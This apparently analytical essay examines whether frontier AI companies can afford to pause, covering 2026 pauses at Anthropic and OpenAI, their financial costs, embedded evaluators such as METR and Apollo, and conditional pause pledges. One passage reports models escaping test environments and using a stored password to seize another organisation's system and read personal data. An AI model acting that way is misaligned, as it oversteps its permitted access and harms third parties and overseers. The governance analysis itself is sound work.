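Both tables assume that the two companies see the same danger, but their leaders may not. Suppose Company A values racing alone at 2.5 because it fears a disaster, while Company B agrees with Decker that disaster is years away and values racing alone at 4. B will race unless its disruption cost reaches 1. If A knows this, it has no confidence that B will pause, so A also races unless its own disruption cost reaches 1. Both companies then have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, even though only B thinks disaster is years away.

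Doubt about B can have the same effect even if B is worried. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is unworried, it can be at most 60% confident that B will pause, which is less than the two thirds it needs. A disruption cost of 0.4 would solve this problem, since A would then need only 40% confidence.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a similar doubt, in which each company fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the companies trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is crazy. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever, but neither will stop first. Stopping first is worthwhile only when trust is high, and even then two sensible companies might race on, though this becomes less likely as trust grows.

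Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is moderate. A company that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by racing until it sees proof. If both companies wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because the rival will see the stop and follow soon afterwards. Embedded evaluators could therefore make companies more willing to wait for each other before they make any company willing to stop first.

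Activists tend to press the companies that say they are worried, since those companies already accept that AI is dangerous. But a worried company may be racing mainly because it doesn't trust the others to slow down. If so, evidence that convinces the least worried company of the danger could lead both to slow down, because that company would expect to gain less from racing alone and the worried one would have a reason to trust it.

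## What a delay costs in customers, revenue and investment

The payoff tables used an invented score of 0 for a company that pauses alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work several times in 2026, which gives a rough idea of the real cost. These cases are imperfect tests because each company chose when to pause and what to exempt, and most of the information about each pause comes from the company itself.

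| When in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier training and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Models had entered outside systems |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Safety, after the Hugging Face attack |
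| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated | Safety and security work |
| From 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Misuse |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

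### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The company also held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Customers began to receive GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause can't have delayed that release for long. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found Astra impressive and thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. If so, OpenAI gained on its main rival in the quarter when it paused, though it might have gained more without pausing.

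The September pause was broader. OpenAI claims that it suffered competitively but gives no figure. It has a reason to stress the harm, because the same statement calls for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. An outside commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) guesses that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pause.

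OpenAI then gave up a whole release when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The money OpenAI had spent on finishing the model brought in no sales, although some of the work probably went into the next one. About seven weeks later, by 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Artificial Analysis index, so the damage to OpenAI's technical standing was small or short-lived, at least on that index.

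The effect on OpenAI's income is much harder to see. The company has not listed its shares, so outsiders have no audited quarterly accounts to check for a loss. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has published such figures, and they cover most of the time it was withholding Mythos. In the second quarter, its revenue grew by 145% to $11.56 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that the company made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. Anthropic could evidently grow very fast on its older models while keeping its strongest one from the public. Amodei describes a cost to Anthropic's technical lead, which doesn't appear in the accounts. The accounts also can't show how much more Anthropic would have earned if it had sold Mythos from February.

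Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when its revenue rose by about 47% to $16.96 billion and it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company had paused some training that summer, but Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slowdown. He says customers disliked several of the Opus models and that Anthropic's data-retention rules discouraged people from using Fable. He also notes that some observers blame the season. If he is right, a company can lose more business by releasing disappointing models than by pausing for a few weeks.

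The summer pause followed a series of accidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, from the company's prospectus, that four models escaped their test environments because an error left them connected to the internet. One used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Continuing would also have had a cost, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order to stop.

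#### The six-week delay

Anthropic has twice described a delay to its next model. In its prospectus of 26 October, it said the delay was to protect the model's weights and other secrets from theft. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei added better alignment as a second reason. Tech Trenches treats both accounts as describing the same delay, which seems likely.

It is too early to measure what this delay costs in sales. If pretraining had begun in November, Anthropic would still have needed to finish it, train the model further and test it before selling it, so any lost revenue will show up in 2027. Customers who left Anthropic in early December can't have left because this model was missing.

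The loss may also be smaller than six weeks of work. A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. In that case Anthropic would lose little, because the delay would change little about its work. The commenter offers no evidence for this, and outsiders have no good way to check.

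Customers are more likely to have noticed the hold on releases. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that some launches slipped as a result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays" but gives no figure. It also reports that Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn.

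#### The 14-day wait and the staff moves

The 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with research on its successors is probably the least burdensome of Anthropic's measures. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they would need 14 days for work they could have done in just under 12, and the wait would set them back by a little over two days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set them back by 10 to 15 days on the same assumption. If new models start to speed up research much more than this, the wait will be a greater burden, and it will also do more to slow the company down.

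Moving staff could cost Anthropic more than the six-week delay, because the moves have no end date. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff have already moved and will work on safety and security indefinitely. They came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models for users). More than 100 others are following them, including several senior leaders from the teams that build the models. This second group is only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, but it must be a larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

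Some of their new work has commercial value too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The weights of a frontier model cost a great deal to make, so Anthropic's owners have a financial interest in protecting them from theft, whether or not they care about AI safety. It might be harder to persuade them to accept a pause for alignment research alone.

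### What Anthropic told its investors

Risk factors, or things that could go wrong for the business, take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that section, Anthropic acknowledges that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious companies. It also warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

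According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus also warns of the opposite danger, that Anthropic's brand and finances could suffer if it fails to manage the risks of AI safely. In Luders's terms, the company has told investors about both a concession cost and a disruption cost, but it hasn't said which is bigger.

These warnings are weak evidence that pauses are expensive. A company about to sell shares lists every risk it can think of, partly so that buyers can't later claim it hid something. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common.

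In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, except by admitting embedded evaluators, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. People who bought shares on this basis accepted occasional delays, but they could reasonably feel misled if the company stopped for a year.

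Investors accepted the delay that Anthropic disclosed. The company first planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78, but it raised the price to $83 and still sold about 980 million of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. By then, the delay of more than a month had been public for over three weeks. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing, but Yeni Şafak attributes this to slower growth and falling prices for AI.

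### The share price on 30 November

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of Amodei's November essay. The rise doesn't necessarily show that investors tolerate delays, because the essay was only one of several possible causes.

The index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so some funds had to buy its shares. According to Nolan, the shares had risen only about 7% at the opening, so more than half of the day's gain came later. That fits with funds buying before the close, but also with investors taking a few hours to read a long essay.

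AI shares in general were recovering from a steep fall. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes gains at chipmakers and data-centre companies. JC Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports that Seagate and Western Digital, which make data storage and don't train frontier models, rose by more than 10%. Rumours also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic didn't confirm them and some experts doubted them, but a trader who believed them might have bought the shares.

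If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, investors had already known about it for five weeks, and a share price should react only to new information. On 30 November, they learned that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional staff.

The shares were also so volatile that one day's movement means little. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that they fell from $111.50 at the first trade on 19 November to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose to close at $121.04 on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) puts their gain on the Friday before the essay at 10.98%. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise either. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile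 post-IPO ride* (2026).

So the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, but it makes it unlikely that many of them expected a six-week delay to badly damage the company. Such a widespread fear would probably have shown up even on a good day for the market.

### Bills that fall due during a pause

Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in spending commitments on 30 September, nearly all of it for computing power. Yeni Şafak gives a lower figure of at least $417 billion, which leaves out contracts that Anthropic could cancel or had only planned. Even the lower figure equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and Anthropic owes it however much it earns.

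One of Anthropic's largest contracts is with a competitor, SpaceXAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms. The full monthly payment would be more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If Anthropic stopped training while SpaceXAI continued, Anthropic would still be paying one of the companies overtaking it.

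A pause doesn't increase these bills, and Anthropic can still use the computers to serve customers or study alignment. But Anthropic signed the contracts expecting much higher revenue. Customers mostly pay by usage, while many of the costs are fixed, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements.

A six-week delay would not bring Anthropic near that point. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised roughly $107 billion more in November from the listing and a private share sale.

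### Did customers move to Google?

Defenders of racing say that customers will leave a company that slows down. Google's Gemini 4 Neon gave Anthropic's customers an alternative at the end of November, but there is very little evidence that any of them switched to it during the delay.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 7.35% on 30 November after the investment bank Jefferies ranked Neon among the best frontier models. The ranking is an opinion about the model's quality, and neither it nor the share price measures customer numbers. Anthropic's shares rose more than twice as much that day, so investors weren't treating one company's gain as the other's loss. Neither company could yet have reported fourth-quarter sales, because the quarter doesn't end until 31 December.

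Figures from before the delay suggest that some customers can switch quickly. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's users spent on models. Developers apparently moved a lot of cheap work to other models and kept paying Anthropic for work they valued more. These figures come from one platform and concern open models more than Google's.

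Prices may matter as much as release dates. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales are weak, anyone who blames the delay will first have to rule out cheaper rivals and the hold on releases.

Yeni Şafak also observes that none of the paid products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. This makes a short pause more dangerous because customers will not wait out of loyalty, but they can also come back when the company releases its next good model. Mowshowitz expects customers to return to Anthropic in the fourth quarter because of Claude Opus 5.5. A pause is therefore riskier if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime or rebuild their software around the rival's model.

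### What directors may weigh against profit

The law gives the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI considerable freedom to pause, although executives sometimes suggest that they owe it to shareholders to keep going.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Delaware's corporation law, which governs the company, also requires it to consider the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. If AI can cause a catastrophe, those people include nearly everyone. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and it protects a decision by informed directors with no personal conflict of interest unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

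A six-week delay to prevent theft would easily pass that test. A year-long pause might pass too, if the directors had studied the danger and believed it was necessary. But the same discretion protects directors who refuse to pause. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they need to own 2% of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Activists would find it harder to win such a case than to raise the $2 million.

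Anthropic's outside shareholders can't easily vote down a pause either. Its founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and hurt employees who own shares, but the founders could choose to bear that commercial pressure.

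OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California conditionally allowed the company to restructure. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the directors must decide questions of safety and security solely on the basis of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests in these decisions. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also order it to reduce a risk, even by halting a release.

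On paper, then, OpenAI can't end a safety pause to stop losing money. But its directors may still consider the race. If they believe humanity is better off with OpenAI in front, they can treat the loss of its lead as harm to the mission, and so as a reason to end the pause. The 2025 terms would stop a director from arguing that a pause will lose customers, but not from arguing that it will put a less careful company ahead. An outsider would have trouble telling which argument had decided the matter.

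### Six weeks and a year

As a rough estimate, if a six-week delay postponed all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, its revenue would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, assuming the third quarter's rate of growth. In a quarter the size of the third, that is about $2.7 billion. This would be a serious shortfall for a company with an operating loss of $567 million, but small compared with its cash. The actual loss would probably be lower, because Anthropic also grows by selling existing models to more people, as it did in the spring. It could be higher if many customers left for good.

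This fits the 2026 cases, in which pauses of a few weeks did no visible lasting damage to either company's technical standing or to Anthropic's ability to raise money. If a frontier company refuses a pause of this length on the grounds that it would be ruinous, it should have to support that claim with figures.

Two features of these cases may make a pause look less costly than it would be for a company that activists had pushed into it. First, the companies chose when to delay, and Anthropic announced its delay only three weeks after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, when it had the top-ranked model to sell. Second, both leading companies held work back in the same few months, so neither faced a main rival working at full speed throughout.

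Each further week of delay does more damage than the last, so the losses from a six-week delay can't simply be multiplied up to a year. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. After a six-week delay, most of its products would still be fairly new. After a year without new models, everything it sold would be more than a year old, and its American rivals, now a few months apart at most, would have released several newer models. Anthropic would keep some of that 80%, since customers often upgrade simply because they can, but many customers could switch to a better model. Catching up afterwards would also be harder if rivals were using AI to speed up their own research.

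Even so, a year's pause might not bankrupt Anthropic. Suppose it had to pay its $895.4 billion of commitments in equal parts over seven years, or about $128 billion a year, and its revenue fell to half the third quarter's rate, or about $34 billion a year. It would be short by about $94 billion a year, before wages and other costs. The cash it held in June and the money it raised in November add up to about $239 billion, which would cover one year of that shortfall but not three. Long before the money ran out, lenders would ask for terms that favored them more, and some of the researchers whose shares had lost value would leave.

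These numbers are guesses about something no frontier company has tried. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. If it does, its 2027 results may provide better evidence of roughly when customers and investors start to lose patience.

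## Whether rivals follow the company that moves first

A short pause may not set a company back much, but it achieves little unless a rival responds. The three months after Amodei's September essay offer a partial test of whether rivals do. Anthropic took one step alone and in public, and its rivals could copy it, adopt a weaker version or ignore it.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time, according to Berkowitz. An hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

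Only Altman made a specific promise. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do it too. He added that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so Anthropic may only have hastened a decision OpenAI was already considering. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American developers.

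Musk's three words did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking all developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months, and that July he launched xAI to build such models.

When Hassabis gave his endorsement in September, he had less power to commit Google than his reputation suggests. In August he had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of developing all of Google's models, according to the Greek news report *Η Google αναδιοργανώνει την ηγεσία της στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Reporter.gr). Hassabis can still try to persuade his colleagues.

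Google, Meta and SpaceXAI later signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. But none appears to have announced embedded evaluators of its own by early December.

### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

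METR has a better claim to independence. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's first long visit had begun in August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so Anthropic was partly promising something it had already started.

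OpenAI took about nine weeks to act on Altman's promise. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, including METR. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Assessor and host | What the assessor gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic may remove some kinds of detail from reports |
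| Accenture at Anthropic | A promise of employee-like access | Anthropic pays it and does other business with it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff on site for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they can freely talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No broad survey of misbehaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and safety tests for six weeks | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
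| Goodfire at OpenAI | A view of models' inner workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its remit is broader at Anthropic, where it can examine models, incidents and safety practices. At OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and on agreed terms. Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The assessors also can't read Slack, where employees discuss their work.

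Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

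Apollo Research's team has a similar right to explain what it couldn't check. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align or control them. The team must keep anything it learns from talking to employees out of its reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

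Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked his colleagues why this was being negotiated when Altman had already made that promise. Transluce's own description supports the researchers' view, so it doesn't rest only on the word of former employees, who may hold a grudge.

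OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reposts a radio network's story, adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. The pilots are also an advance on OpenAI's earlier practice. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

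Anthropic's arrangements aren't all generous either. It has three levels of access, and only METR had the highest in mid-October. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also limited what METR could publish, redacting parts of METR's first report. OpenAI has copied something closer to Anthropic's lower levels of access than to its highest.

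It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI did because of Anthropic. Altman's promise responded directly to Amodei. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House accord, and that California sued the company around the same time over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. By November, OpenAI would have had reasons to admit outsiders even if Anthropic had never done so.

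### How a safer practice is supposed to spread

Amodei attributes such copying to a "race to the top", in which recruits put pressure on the rest of the industry. He writes that when a few recruits tell the companies they turned down that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the whole industry.

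On Amodei's account, a rival copies a practice to avoid losing good staff, whether or not it shares the leader's values. That is plausible in an industry where a few researchers matter a great deal. But the evidence is his recollection, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or say how faithfully a rival copied it.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead other companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise one of its practices without caring much about it, and other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That mistake could do some good in the short run, but a company that copied the practice because of it might drop the practice after learning that few recruits cared.

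Recruits also see an announcement more easily than the terms behind it, so a company can win some of the credit for embedded evaluators without giving them much access. OpenAI's pilots drew criticism because the assessors published the terms and former employees compared those terms with Altman's promise. If the terms had not been published, the two companies' programmes would have looked much more alike.

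Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to improve others' practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Google's experience this year gives some support to Mowshowitz. The company was late in releasing a model that could compete with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its shares fell by 7% when it raised its planned spending on AI without giving a date for the new model, though some investors may have disliked the spending itself. Two weeks later, in August, it reorganised its AI leadership. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Google had to keep moving fast. Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress had evidently put Google under pressure to catch up, and its managers already knew what to copy.

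### Google and Meta carry on

Google caught up in the weeks after Hassabis endorsed the essay. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to the technology site 9to5Google. By the end of November it had added Carbon and Neon, and Carbon had briefly led the Artificial Analysis index.

These releases don't prove that Google ignored Amodei. The models were probably in training before September, and he had asked for slower growth in capabilities, not for companies to hold back finished models. But Google had just regained the lead when its rivals were holding back some of their work, and it isn't known to have postponed any training in response. A company that has spent a year behind its competitors may see their delays mainly as a chance to overtake them.

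Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed more openly. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He apparently thinks each company can take extra time when its own model needs it.

This is closer to Sacks's position than to Amodei's. If Meta delayed a model without waiting for its rivals, competition left it at least some freedom to be careful. But a company that slows down only when it finds faults in its own models has no reason to slow down when a rival finds faults in a different model.

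### Did anyone delay training because a rival had?

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have slowed down because a rival did so first. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted or postponed training in 2026, sometimes within weeks of each other, but each gave its own reasons, such as an accident with its models or weak security. The close timing alone doesn't show that one was following the other.

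One company's accident may still have made another more careful. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. If Anthropic's managers followed this advice, OpenAI's failure influenced them more than its pause did. Companies may also be reluctant to admit following a competitor, so their published reasons could hide some imitation.

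Anthropic's latest delay has given rivals their best opportunity so far to follow. The company disclosed the delay in its prospectus five weeks before Amodei's November essay, so OpenAI and Google had time to respond. Neither is known to have postponed a training run to match it.

Anthropic's delay isn't a fair test of Irving's limited unilateral pause, however, because its length didn't depend on what rivals did. No frontier company has tried a pause whose length depends on its rivals' actions.

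### Facial recognition in June 2020

When one technology company has admitted inspectors or given up sales, others have sometimes followed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American companies limited their facial recognition businesses within four days.

| Company and date | What it gave up | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Selling general-purpose facial recognition software | It won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
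| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of its Rekognition software for a year | It extended the ban in May 2021 until further notice |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Sales to American police until a national law governed the technology | It banned American police from using one of its newer AI services for facial recognition in 2024 |

At first sight, IBM's decision to move first looks like a success. It acted on a Monday, and by Thursday two much larger cloud businesses had joined it. Two of the limits also outlasted the protests by years. Amazon promised a ban of only 12 months but kept it in place afterward.

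But Google had arguably moved before IBM. In December 2018, it announced that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon kept selling its software to police for another 18 months, despite opposition from civil liberties groups and some of its own shareholders and employees. Then the protests of June 2020 put all three companies under pressure in the same week. The other two would probably have done something even if IBM had said nothing, although its announcement made it more awkward for them to stay silent.

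None of the three gave up much. News reports at the time described IBM's facial recognition business as small. Microsoft said it didn't sell the technology to American police departments, so it was promising not to start. Amazon had some police customers, but they brought in a tiny part of its income, and it still let organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims use the software.

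The companies' promises were also narrow. Microsoft's covered police departments but not federal agencies, and the American Civil Liberties Union soon published emails showing that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration. IBM said its British contract was consistent with its 2020 promise because it still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition.

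Specialist vendors kept selling facial recognition to American police. They included Clearview AI, which built its search tool from billions of photographs taken from the internet, and established suppliers such as NEC and Idemia. A police force that lost access to Rekognition could buy from one of them. In Luders's terms, the large companies were accommodators, because they could satisfy the protesters at little cost. Clearview resisted because it would have lost most of its business by agreeing.

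A frontier AI company can be in Microsoft's position on one issue and Clearview's on another. Admitting a few evaluators affects its business about as little as the police limits affected Microsoft's. But training new models is as central to its business as police work is to Clearview's, so activists should expect it to behave more like Clearview on that issue.

### The price of following

Rivals have followed quickly when following required little of them. Three leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, which required nothing further. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators almost as quickly, but the evaluators took nine weeks to arrive and got much less than Altman had promised. Delaying training is a greater sacrifice than any of these steps, and no rival is known to have copied a delay.

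These cases are too few to establish a rule, and three months is a short time to judge a new practice. Rivals may also respond differently to a bigger sacrifice. A company that stopped all its frontier training and invited others to join would put them in a much harder position than Anthropic did with its six-week delay.

Still, supporters of a pause can't point to any frontier company that delayed training because another did, which weakens one part of the case for moving first. They would do better to hope for a response from legislators or from employees at rival companies. They may also be able to learn from June 2020, when Amazon acted only after protesters had put pressure on the whole industry. Rivals are more likely to follow a company that pauses when they are also under pressure.

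When rivals do copy a step, activists can influence how much of it they copy. Activists can ask OpenAI for the same terms Anthropic gave METR, including the freedom to investigate incidents and publish without approval. When Transluce publishes the requests that OpenAI refused, activists will be able to ask for those specifically. OpenAI would find it harder to claim that such access is unworkable while a close competitor is already granting it.

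## What a promise to slow down if rivals do is worth

A frontier company that refuses to slow down first can still promise to slow down if its rivals do. In 2026 leaders at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all made statements that sounded like this promise, and activists have asked for explicit ones. If every leading company made the promise and meant it, they could slow down together without any of them falling behind. But all three statements are too vague for anyone to tell when the company would have to slow down.

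### What the companies said

Demis Hassabis gave the simplest version of this promise at the World Economic Forum in January, saying in remarks that Fudenberg and Koh quote that he would probably advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. A single rival could therefore prevent it. Advocating a pause is also a weaker commitment than carrying one out, and Hassabis has since stopped running Google DeepMind. He did not say what would stop or who would verify that the others had stopped.

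Anthropic went further on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, so Chinese companies would probably have to join. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it didn't settle any of these.

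Sam Altman's position is the vaguest. In July he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). In September he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026). By 12 October he had told Time that "it is a good time to slow down", as quoted in *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

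Altman's words to Time contain no condition, so if now is a good time to slow down, OpenAI doesn't have to wait for anyone. But Khaleej Times reports that he told employees he hoped other labs would follow, though some might not agree. He seems to have had a shared slowdown in mind, but he didn't say which companies had to join, what work would stop or who would judge.

### Four tests for a pledge

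A conditional pledge is worth more when the company can't easily deny that it has to act. That requires a specific trigger, a defined action, a way for outsiders to check, and a penalty for breaking the promise.

The trigger is the event that requires a company to act on its promise. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, criticises a trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that depends on "generational improvement" in models over "several months". OpenAI defines neither phrase, and researchers can't measure the underlying progress precisely. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pretraining is becoming more efficient ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so two honest people could disagree about whether the trigger had occurred.

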